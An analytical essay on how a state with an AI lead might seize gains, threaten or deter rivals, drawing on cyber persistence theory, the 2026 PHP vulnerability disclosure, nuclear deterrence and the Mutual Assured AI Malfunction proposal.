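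Chesney and colleagues raise the possibility that secrecy declines as scale increases, which may bring the two kinds of gain closer together. A spy can copy files for a year unnoticed, but the owner of an exchange will notice the loss of $6 billion. The larger a cyber theft, the more likely the victim and its government will have to decide openly how to respond.

### Whether constant campaigning is stable

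Cyber persistence theory also predicts stability. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that if rivals keep acting against each other, they will learn where the limits are and settle into a predictable competition. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt this. They compare a stable system to a thermostat, which counteracts changes in temperature, and see nothing in cyberspace that works like one.

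Part of the difficulty is that each side sees its own actions as replies to the other's. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed the United States was behind two earlier embarrassments, the Panama Papers leak and the exposure of Russian doping at the Olympics. Washington saw the interference as an unprovoked attack that called for a response. An earlier Lawfare essay similarly objects to the phrase "agreed competition" because the United States regarded both the interference and China's theft of intellectual property as hostile acts it had never agreed to.

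Healey and Snyder distinguish between rivals that want to do as well as they can and rivals that want to dominate. The first kind may limit themselves because they would lose more by escalating than they would gain. Rivals that want to dominate have more to lose by falling behind, so they may take greater risks before giving way. Healey and Snyder think cyber persistence theory assumes something like the first kind of rivalry, while American officials now often speak of dominance.

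Fischerkeller acknowledged in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, a 2023 briefing, that "winning too much" could lead an opponent to resort to arms. A series of small cyber gains can therefore be limited in the same way as salami tactics on land, because the victim may start responding to the total instead of the latest gain.

Eight years after the United States adopted persistent engagement, Healey and Snyder see no obvious reduction in its adversaries' activity, and they think the consequences are getting worse. This doesn't prove that the strategy failed, because nobody knows how much those adversaries would have done without it. It is also what one would expect if exploitation is as rewarding as the theory holds, but it is a poor result for a strategy that was supposed to produce stability.

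One of the steepest declines that Healey and Snyder know of followed political pressure. In 2013 the Obama administration began to press China publicly about its theft of commercial secrets. In 2015, while the United States was preparing sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal such secrets to help its companies. The agreement did not cover spying on governments, so it would not have prevented the theft of the personnel records. American officials and security companies reported a large fall in commercial theft. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the United States could keep the concession only by applying pressure again.

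## Could an AI leader seize gains without showing its lead?

Many writers on AI and international security expect the most capable AI systems to give one state a large advantage over the others. They have written much less about how that state would turn its advantage into gains. An AI leader, meaning a state with AI systems markedly more capable than those of its rivals, could back its demands with threats. The record on territory suggests that it might take things quietly instead. That argument rests on five premises:

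1. The leader's advantage would shrink if it showed what it could do.
2. The leader can keep its lead secret.
3. The lead yields gains that the leader can take without a rival's cooperation.
4. Limited gains are enough for the leader.
5. Rivals will relent instead of fighting over each gain.

No single writer seems to hold all five. On the first, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by a blogger writing as pimpale, distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after rivals learn of them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew. A leader can profit from a public capability just by threatening to use it, but has to use a covert one to profit from it. On the second, *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), says that rivals may find it almost impossible to see an advance made inside a small data centre. On the third,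 Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that sole possession of powerful AI might allow the United States to design "wonder weapons", carry out devastating cyber-attacks or run very effective influence operations. It doesn't say that the United States could take such gains the way states take islands, so that step is an inference from the research on territory.

The last two premises are also inferences. Altman's work supports them for seizures of land, where the fait accompli suits limited aims and depends on the defender's reluctance to fight. People who write about an AI lead usually have larger aims in mind. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage" and warns that authoritarians could use it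 to conquer the world.

The first three premises concern the lead itself, and events in 2026 provide some evidence about them.

### What a warning would spoil

An AI leader would probably have both public and covert capabilities. Suppose its factories, run largely by AI, could build drones ten times as fast as a rival's. The rival could respond with factories or alliances of its own, but that would take years, so the leader would lose little by inviting foreign attachés to tour the production line. Revealing a software flaw that nobody else has noticed could lose the leader its advantage, because the rival may be able to repair the flaw in days.

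Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, show what happens when word of such a weakness gets out. They let an attacker take control of a vulnerable server without a password. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a PHP developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it and the maintainers could not agree on a fix.

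On 30 July 2026 Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, began studying PHP through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cyber-security models. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), Calif found ways to exploit PHP within days and reported an attack to the maintainers on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The companies then tried to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they "almost pulled it off".

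The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. On 20 October somebody posted their identification numbers on a public forum, apparently by accident. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a user unaware of any restrictions. The post contained no technical details, but PHP's maintainers brought the patch forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. On the morning of 21 October another company, Chainguard, released repaired software more than six hours early, which let anyone look for the flaws by comparing the old and new versions.

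Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline without waiting for the patch. The European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider cutting vulnerable applications off from the internet, as Poireault reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

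Attackers were also moving quickly. Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patch came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). Popular AI adds that Amazon reported broad exploitation after the disclosure. When WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released an emergency patch that July, attackers began using the flaw it fixed about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

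Like the opening of a coercive threat, the forum post revealed that a serious weakness existed but not what it was, and defenders began reducing their exposure within a day. A state that threatened to take over a rival's servers unless it got its way would reveal at least as much. Its target would be worse off than PHP's users in one respect, because nobody would have spent ten weeks preparing a patch. But the target could still disconnect its most important systems and use its own AI models to search for the flaw. Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem on the same day, which suggests that capable searchers can find the same flaw. Both were using OpenAI's models, though, so a rival with weaker ones might take much longer.

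A disclosed flaw stays usable for a while. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. A warned rival would presumably fix its military networks and central bank long before its town council websites, so a leader that made a threat would lose its most valuable targets first.

### Secrets that expire anyway

The PHP case also complicates the first premise, because a secret can lose its value even if its holder never mentions it. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the forum post. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the attackers were at most about ten weeks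 behind.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds and reports a given flaw. After about six and a half months, the leader has only an even chance of still being able to use it. If an operation needs five such flaws at once, and each is discovered independently, the chance that all five survive falls to half in about six weeks. A state with secrets of this kind may therefore have a reason to use them early rather than save them for a crisis in which it could make a demand, regardless of what a threat would reveal.

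A very large lead might reduce what the leader gives up by making a threat, which is the opposite of what the first premise implies. Green and Long expect states to reveal a clandestine capability when they can replace it. If the leader's models find flaws by the hundred, the leader can use up two or three to prove that a threat is real and still have plenty left.

The leader would still have to worry about how defenders responded. After the PHP flaws were disclosed, the security company Wiz used AI models from Google and OpenAI to look for variants and check the patches. A rival that had watched its power grid fail in a demonstration would search far more widely, and might find many of the flaws the leader held in reserve. Whether the leader could find new flaws faster than the rival fixed existing ones would depend on how far ahead the leader's models were.

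The first premise therefore seems right for a leader whose advantage is a few secrets that a rival could neutralise. It is doubtful for a leader with an almost unlimited supply of such secrets, and wrong for one whose advantage is industrial output.

### Can anyone hide an AI lead?

Rivals already know roughly who is ahead. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* describes a two-country race in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and computing power, while China has low-cost models, many engineers and ample energy. In December 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by some months, but they are the best models that anyone can download and run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, lists how to regulate these "increasingly capable" models among the decisions facing the United States.

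A foreign government can measure this public gap by buying a subscription, but the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. The real gap could be wider than the public one, or narrower if Chinese companies are holding back more. JPMorganChase says it is hard to judge who is ahead partly because the information environment is opaque.

The computing infrastructure behind AI is harder to hide than the models. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and say that the largest American cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. They think it is plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a project to develop superintelligence would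 probably be too large for a state to keep secret, so rivals would see it coming and could interfere.

This is compatible with the OpenAI paper's remark about small data centres because the two claims concern different secrets. Katzke and Futerman are writing about the effort to build a vastly more capable system, while Pruet and colleagues are writing about what somebody might discover with an existing one. A rival can work out how much computing the leader has by counting the buildings and estimating their electricity use, but not whether the machines are answering customers' questions or looking for flaws in the rival's air-defence software.

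Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a reason to expect this confusion to last. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they argue that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so similar in function, that inspectors could tell them apart only by gaining access to a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present industry better, since the same model can write one company's software and search another's software for weaknesses.

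Even Washington seems to think it knows too little about advanced AI systems. A recent RAND strategy recommends that the United States develop tools to understand the most advanced systems at home and abroad, including the computing power behind them, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

### Secrets held by companies

Companies hold the lead in AI, which also complicates treating the AI leader as a state. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that firms' commercial incentives will influence how AI capabilities develop and spread. Those incentives mostly work against secrecy. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing needs customers and investors, and it attracts both by showing what its models can do.

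OpenAI's handling of the PHP flaws shows the limits of a company's interest in secrecy. It helped keep the flaws secret for ten weeks because attackers could have used the information. On the day the patch came out, it announced that its models had helped find the flaws and called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". A government that hoped to use similar flaws against a rival would have wanted them to stay secret and unpatched.

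A government could buy what it needs. Patell and Guest note that the American military has already made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that the government may become more closely involved with such companies in future. But it would have to persuade or compel a company to withhold a profitable product, or to leave its customers exposed to a flaw the company knew about. About 70 per cent of websites use PHP, including many American ones, so keeping a PHP flaw secret could leave American sites exposed too.

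Leaks are the other danger, but the PHP case is more encouraging than it looks for anyone trying to keep a flaw secret. OpenAI, Calif, Wiz and the PHP maintainers kept the technical details private from August until late October. The details leaked through three mistakes in about a day, when the group was about to publish them. An intelligence agency planning to exploit a flaw would never have to coordinate a public release, so it could avoid the stage at which these details leaked.

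Espionage is a more serious threat than accidents. Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that China had a clear path to becoming competitive unless American laboratories drastically improved their security. A rival that stole a leading model would learn what the model could do and could then run it, so one theft might end both the leader's secrecy and its lead.

Secrecy can also fail because rivals may believe in a lead that the state doesn't have. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the abilities of its developer, DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent, as an extension of American state power. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Sarah Kreps expects a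 long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities to be more dangerous than the arrival of the technology. If they are right, a state that keeps quiet about its AI can't count on rivals to assume that it has no lead. This agrees with Slantchev's finding that concealment works less well when a surprise would be devastating.

The second premise is therefore false as stated. An AI leader can't hide that it leads, though it can probably hide particular discoveries for some months. That is enough secrecy for a seizure, since Russia took Crimea with an army everyone knew it had. A lead that rivals know about in general but not in detail may suit a challenger better than a completely secret one, because the hidden details help it make the gain and its known strength discourages the rival from trying to reverse it.

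### What a lead could take from a rival

Recent studies predict that a large AI lead would bring many benefits, but they generally examine how much power a state would gain rather than what it would take from others, and a state can gain power without taking anything. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, for example, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence with the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

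The table applies that distinction to the benefits these studies mention most often. The last column is an inference from the definition of a fait accompli.

| Benefit | Example | What the rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Copying files, moving money, controlling a network | Secrets, money or control |
| Intelligence | Working out a weapon design from public facts | The secrecy of the design, but not the design |
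| Influence operations | Changing opinion before an election | Nothing, unless its own people act differently |
| Weapons | Finding submarines | Safety, but not the submarines |
| Growth | Producing cheaper energy | Customers and relative strength |

Only cyber operations clearly take something that the rival holds. A lead in them may also come early. Pruet and colleagues discuss "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas and ordinary ones elsewhere, and give cyber-security as their example. A leader with such AI might be able to empty a rival's accounts well before it could threaten the rival's army. A theft that the rival didn't notice would still not be a fait accompli, but one too large to miss, like North Korea's largest theft of cryptocurrency, could be.

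An intelligence lead might produce gains that are even harder to notice. Pruet and colleagues divide secrets into social ones, such as what ministers said about a war plan, and technological ones, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. A sufficiently capable AI could discover a technological secret without stealing it. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the method behind most secure communication online, and kept it hidden for years, but outside researchers later discovered the idea independently and published it. If a leader worked out the trick of physics behind a rival's most secret weapon, the rival would have no intrusion to detect.

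Social secrets matter more for seizures. A challenger mainly has to estimate what the defender will tolerate, and Argentina's junta got this badly wrong when it seized the Falklands in 1982. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in an extreme case, AI could approximate the content of a private discussion that nobody had leaked or spied on. A state with that ability should make fewer such mistakes. But a month before the landing, the British cabinet had made no decision to retake the islands, so there was no secret decision to infer. An AI would have had to predict how ministers would react to a humiliation that had not yet happened, which is probably much harder than reconstructing what they had already said.

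Better planning could help in a similar way. Pruet and colleagues describe operations with a "trap" structure, in which a move looks attractive at first but turns out badly several decisions later. A state whose AI plans further ahead than its rival's could set traps the rival can't see. Salami tactics have something like this structure, because accepting each slice looks sensible until the total becomes intolerable.

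Influence operations look less promising as a way to seize gains. They work only if the rival's voters or officials do what the leader wants, and those people can change their minds. The leader might also have little advantage here. In the RAND collection, Fearon expects AI to put mass subversion within reach of individuals and small groups.

### New weapons and faster growth

Pruet and colleagues illustrate how AI might upset the military balance by imagining that it makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it otherwise would have in a century. The United States would not yet have sent the last of its twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines on its first deployment, but the science of detecting them would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of the submarines' life.

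A leader that could find a rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that ability secret, since a rival that learned of it might move them, as the Soviet Union did. But finding the submarines takes nothing from the rival and only improves the leader's position in a war it may never fight. To gain from it, the leader would have to either threaten the rival, which would reveal at least part of the secret, or seize something else in the belief that the rival would be less able to retaliate.

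Other new weapons might help more directly with taking territory, though perhaps less than enthusiasts expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that an AGI could in principle find the cheapest way through prepared enemy defences, but adds that this "would still be far from free". That matters less to a challenger seeking a fait accompli, which would usually avoid prepared defences and look for unoccupied territory, such as an empty reef. States already seize such places without advanced AI, so the extra benefit may be small.

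Armed forces also have to learn to use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on this learning. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Economic growth may be the largest benefit, and it fits the third premise worst. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than any so far. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told them that a country that "goes quiet" and comes back with fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy. Such a country would hide its plans as a challenger does, but its gains would come from its own factories. Rivals would lose customers but would have no territory to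 recover and no act of force to answer.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when an early lead of this sort would last. It models the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use generates experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads faded as the follower imitated the leader or adjusted its investment. In others, these feedback loops turned a modest lead into extreme dominance. Runaway self-improvement by AI could cause this, but it wasn't necessary.

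Sytsma also finds that the follower has a much better chance of stopping the process while the gap is small, which could give the leader a reason to hide its lead. But the follower can do most about a lead that grows through wide use and reinvestment, and a state can hardly conceal that it is putting AI into offices and factories across its economy. A lead that grows because AI improves AI inside a few data centres would be easier to conceal, and the leader would need to hide it only briefly, because the follower can generally do little about it once it is under way. In either case, the leader doesn't have to seize anything or threaten anyone as long as its rivals leave it alone.

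## When an AI leader would need threats or open strength

Rivals may interfere with an AI leader, and the leader may want more than it can seize in small steps. If it wants dominance, its rivals stand to lose much more than they would if it seized an island.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. They think this state could then stop every other AI programme, by threat or military action, and make its dominance permanent.

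### Stopping a rival's programme

A leader could try to stop or outpace a rival's AI programme in several ways, and few of them resemble a land grab.

| Aim | What the leader would have to do | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A halt that inspectors can check | Get the rival to agree and to keep admitting inspectors | Coercion or a bargain |
| Destruction of the programme | Disable data centres, power supplies and chip factories on a large scale | Brute force |
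| A slower programme | Sabotage one project at a time | Fait accompli, if the rival notices and relents |
| A wider lead | Expand its own computing capacity in small steps | None, since it takes nothing the rival holds |

A verified halt lasts only as long as the rival consents to it. As Vaynman and Volpe note in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, inspectors would also need far more access than they do at a nuclear power station, where they learn little about the country's conventional forces. A leader can't seize and hold that access the way troops can seize and hold a reef.

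Destroying a rival's AI programme would not require the rival's consent, but it would probably mean a major war. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Sabotaging one training run at a time is more like a fait accompli, but the rival can restart the run, just as Iran replaced its broken centrifuges.

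The leader can more easily divide its own growth into small steps. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China never saw an obvious moment to intervene. Delaney also notes that this might not work, because a country can be deterred even when it doesn't know which actions would provoke a response. Russia doesn't know exactly which of its jets or drones a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more of them if it knew that nobody would ever fire.

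A rival that suspects a bid for dominance also has less reason to judge each step separately. In the earlier example based on Maass's model of salami tactics, the rival lost 4 by retaliating. If it fears further losses of 20 from doing nothing, it should resist the taking of even a worthless slice, as long as resistance has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing those losses. Sytsma's simulations of economic competition suggest that a follower's chances are best while the gap is small. So a rival that expects domination should resist early if it resists at all, and a leader with unlimited aims is most likely to meet resistance while its gains are still small.

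The leader might want less than dominance. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not use them to disarm it. Delaney adds that a state able to defeat every rival might still expect to lose too much by trying, particularly if some of a rival's nuclear weapons would survive.

### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon doubts that advanced AI would make dominance possible. His chapter for Kreps and colleagues starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

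Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. An AI leader with a vast economy and swarms of drones would be much stronger in a conflict without nuclear weapons, but to prevail over a nuclear power it would still have to accept a risk of nuclear war.

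To escape the auction, the leader would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or stop nearly every weapon from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. The rival could deploy decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Its generals could even choose between plans by a private coin toss, which no AI could predict without information it lacks.

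Missile defence has a similar weakness, because missiles aren't the only way to deliver a bomb. A rival facing a nearly perfect shield could smuggle weapons into the leader's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon can't rule out an AI that takes control of enemy officers' minds. But he thinks people can't have a useful discussion about policy if they may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow.

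Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expressed much the same view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. They point out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. Lalwani also doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

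Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that the deterrent would survive a large AI lead. Winter-Levy accepts part of this concern. If AI improves faster than a rival can adapt its forces, there may be a temporary "window" in which those forces are vulnerable. The rival would probably notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors. It might not notice if the leader's AI got much better at reading the satellite images and intercepted signals the leader already collects, even though this could be the breakthrough it most needs to know about.

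### Would this push a leader toward small seizures?

If Fearon is right, an AI leader can't safely take anything vital from a nuclear-armed rival. It may still be able to take marginal territory, or larger amounts from states without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenians had held since the 1990s, and he expects similar advantages for the first states that exploit AI on the battlefield. He also guesses that the technology will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them.

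Strategists have long worried that nuclear weapons make small conflicts more likely by making large ones too dangerous, an idea they call the stability-instability paradox. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists it among the ideas from nuclear strategy that may help people think about AI. Some historical evidence supports it. In Sechser's data, nuclear powers won no land from non-nuclear states by threatening them, and Pakistan attempted a limited seizure at Kargil a year after it tested nuclear weapons. But that attempt failed, so it gives a challenger little encouragement.

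Nuclear deterrence also restricts threats and seizures in much the same way. Winter-Levy says it leaves room for coercion but sets "an upper bound", because a nuclear state can raise the risk of war whenever an adversary threatens its territory or the survival of its government. His example is the United States, whose economy he puts at about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States can pressure Russia over many things, but not over anything Russia would risk nuclear war to keep.

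So a nuclear-armed rival gives an AI leader a strong reason to keep its aims small, but no particular reason to seize things instead of demanding them. The other reasons for preferring seizure, such as surprise, apply whether or not the rival has nuclear weapons.

### Rivals that strike first

A rival might attack the leader's AI programme before the leader had taken anything, to prevent a future loss, much as Israel has attacked nuclear facilities in countries it feared would build a bomb. In the RAND collection, Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models and the people who build them.

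As Mueller argues, whether a rival does this depends more on what its leaders believe than on the facts about AI. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike would fail, but a government that fears one could still attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise warns that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

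A hidden lead makes a rival's beliefs about relative strength less reliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyber-attacks had already compromised its forces. A rival that underestimates the leader may resist a seizure, as in Fearon's fait accompli model, but one that overestimates it may attack to stop a bid for dominance that the leader isn't making. The leader can't easily correct either mistake without revealing something about its capabilities.

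There isn't much sign yet that China is considering such an attack. Mazarr reads most reports as showing that Chinese officials see the competition as gradual, with spreading AI through the economy mattering as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. In that case it would want to steal from American laboratories rather than sabotage them, because sabotage would only delay the technology it hoped to copy.

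### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states turn this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this response, none would have much reason to try.

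The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear states promise to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished building the AI it fears. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as the clearest trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss red lines, explain how they would escalate, and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

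For an AI leader, this would remove the restraint by rivals that a fait accompli depends on, since they would already have announced that they would not accept the result. Critics doubt that rivals could carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress.

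Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyber-attack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is fairly weak evidence, because hostile states may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and President Obama's vague red line in Syria failed. Their answer to the worry that a recursion would be over before anyone could respond is better. They say that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence.

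Mazarr's objection is harder to answer. Nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Each would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, knowing it might lose the chance to act if it waited too long. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without their proposal. They may well be right, but that doesn't show that announcing the threat would reduce the danger.

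Delaney has tried to put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | About 60% |
| If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

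Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe. But an American government judging whether its rival would relent should look at only the first two, which give a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage. These are one researcher's guesses about a bid for superintelligence, not about the seizure of a reef.

The third claim also shows that the weaker side could use a fait accompli. Delaney's examples of milder sabotage include cyber-attacks and hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. China could damage a training run in one of these ways and bet that the United States would not go to war over it. The AI leader would then be the defender and would have to decide whether the loss was worth a fight.

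MAIM could also encourage secrecy. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to sabotage US projects and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly. Hendrycks and Khoja fear this outcome because they think a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic.

### The case for an open lead

A visible lead may do more to discourage an attack than a hidden one. Mueller thinks the visible strength of American forces and the size of the country's AI industry already make a large attack unattractive. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, because a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has no reason to fear retaliation. The leader therefore gains from showing that it can trace such attacks, even if it doesn't explain how.

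Openness could also reassure allies, who can't rely on a capability they have never heard of. Hendrycks and Khoja add that allies would have reason to worry about a secret project, since they too would suffer if its developers lost control of a superintelligence. Mueller suggests that bringing allies into the project might also make it less threatening to China, if China thought they would restrain the United States.

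Sarah Kreps goes further in the RAND collection, arguing that a fast, transparent race could be safer than a slow, secretive one because governments would form similar expectations about what AI can do. In the same volume, Miles Brundage objects that fast races lead companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Both could be right, since a government can publish what its systems do without hurrying to build them.

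The leader would also need to show its lead to get a bargain. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits. China would have little reason to accept unless it believed it had lost.

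But the evidence that convinces China it is losing might also lead it to attack while it still can. China would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States was dominant. Cebul and colleagues described the same problem for powerful states in general. Delaney suggests that the United States give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and have the AI block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. This would be a new way for a state to bind itself, but China would need to inspect the system to confirm the rule was there, and the United States might not want to accept the constraint.

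Openness can also go wrong if the leader exaggerates. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do in war or coercion while its rivals feel insecure. He concedes that AI companies, which need to attract investors, have much more influence over these expectations than the government.

Other proposals try to make the rival's fears matter less. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each makes its own programme and society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr would also disperse and conceal parts of the AI industry to protect them. That would make it harder for China to see what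 the United States was building, so a leader that wants to reassure its rivals has to decide how much protection to give up.

### Short, long and growing leads

How long a lead will last, and whether it is growing, affects what the leader should do with it.

| Lead | Quiet seizure | Threat | Open strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Useful if the gain will outlast the lead | Weak, since the rival can stall | Of little use in bargaining |
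| Long and steady | Possible, but with no hurry | Stronger, within nuclear limits | Useful for deterrence and lasting bargains |
| Growing | Risky, since it may provoke an early attack | Risky for the same reason | Useful if it reassures the rival |

A leader only a few months ahead has the best reason to consider a fait accompli. A rival that expects to catch up in six months can respond to an ultimatum by negotiating until then. Even if it agreed to a halt, it could expel the inspectors once it had caught up. If the leader had seized an island instead, it would still hold the island, although the rival could by then be strong enough to take it back. Vaynman and Volpe expect leads to be short and hard to measure, which they think will discourage dramatic moves. Short, uncertain leads discourage small seizures less, since the leader risks less if it has misjudged its advantage.

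A leader with a long and steady lead can use up a few secrets to make a threat believable, and the rival can't simply wait. The leader can also pursue concessions that need years of cooperation, such as inspections. But the rival's nuclear weapons would still limit what the leader could demand, and the leader would have to convince the rival that complying wouldn't lead to another demand.

A leader whose advantage is growing has the most to lose from a seizure, so it has the same reason to wait as the rising state in Hastey's model. Suppose that a growing AI lead will be worth 100 to the leader if nobody interferes, but only 20 if rivals sabotage it. Taking an island worth 10 is then a mistake if it raises the chance of sabotage by more than 12.5 percentage points. A threat could also provoke sabotage, so such a leader would usually do better to leave the island alone and try to convince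 its rivals that they can accept its lead.
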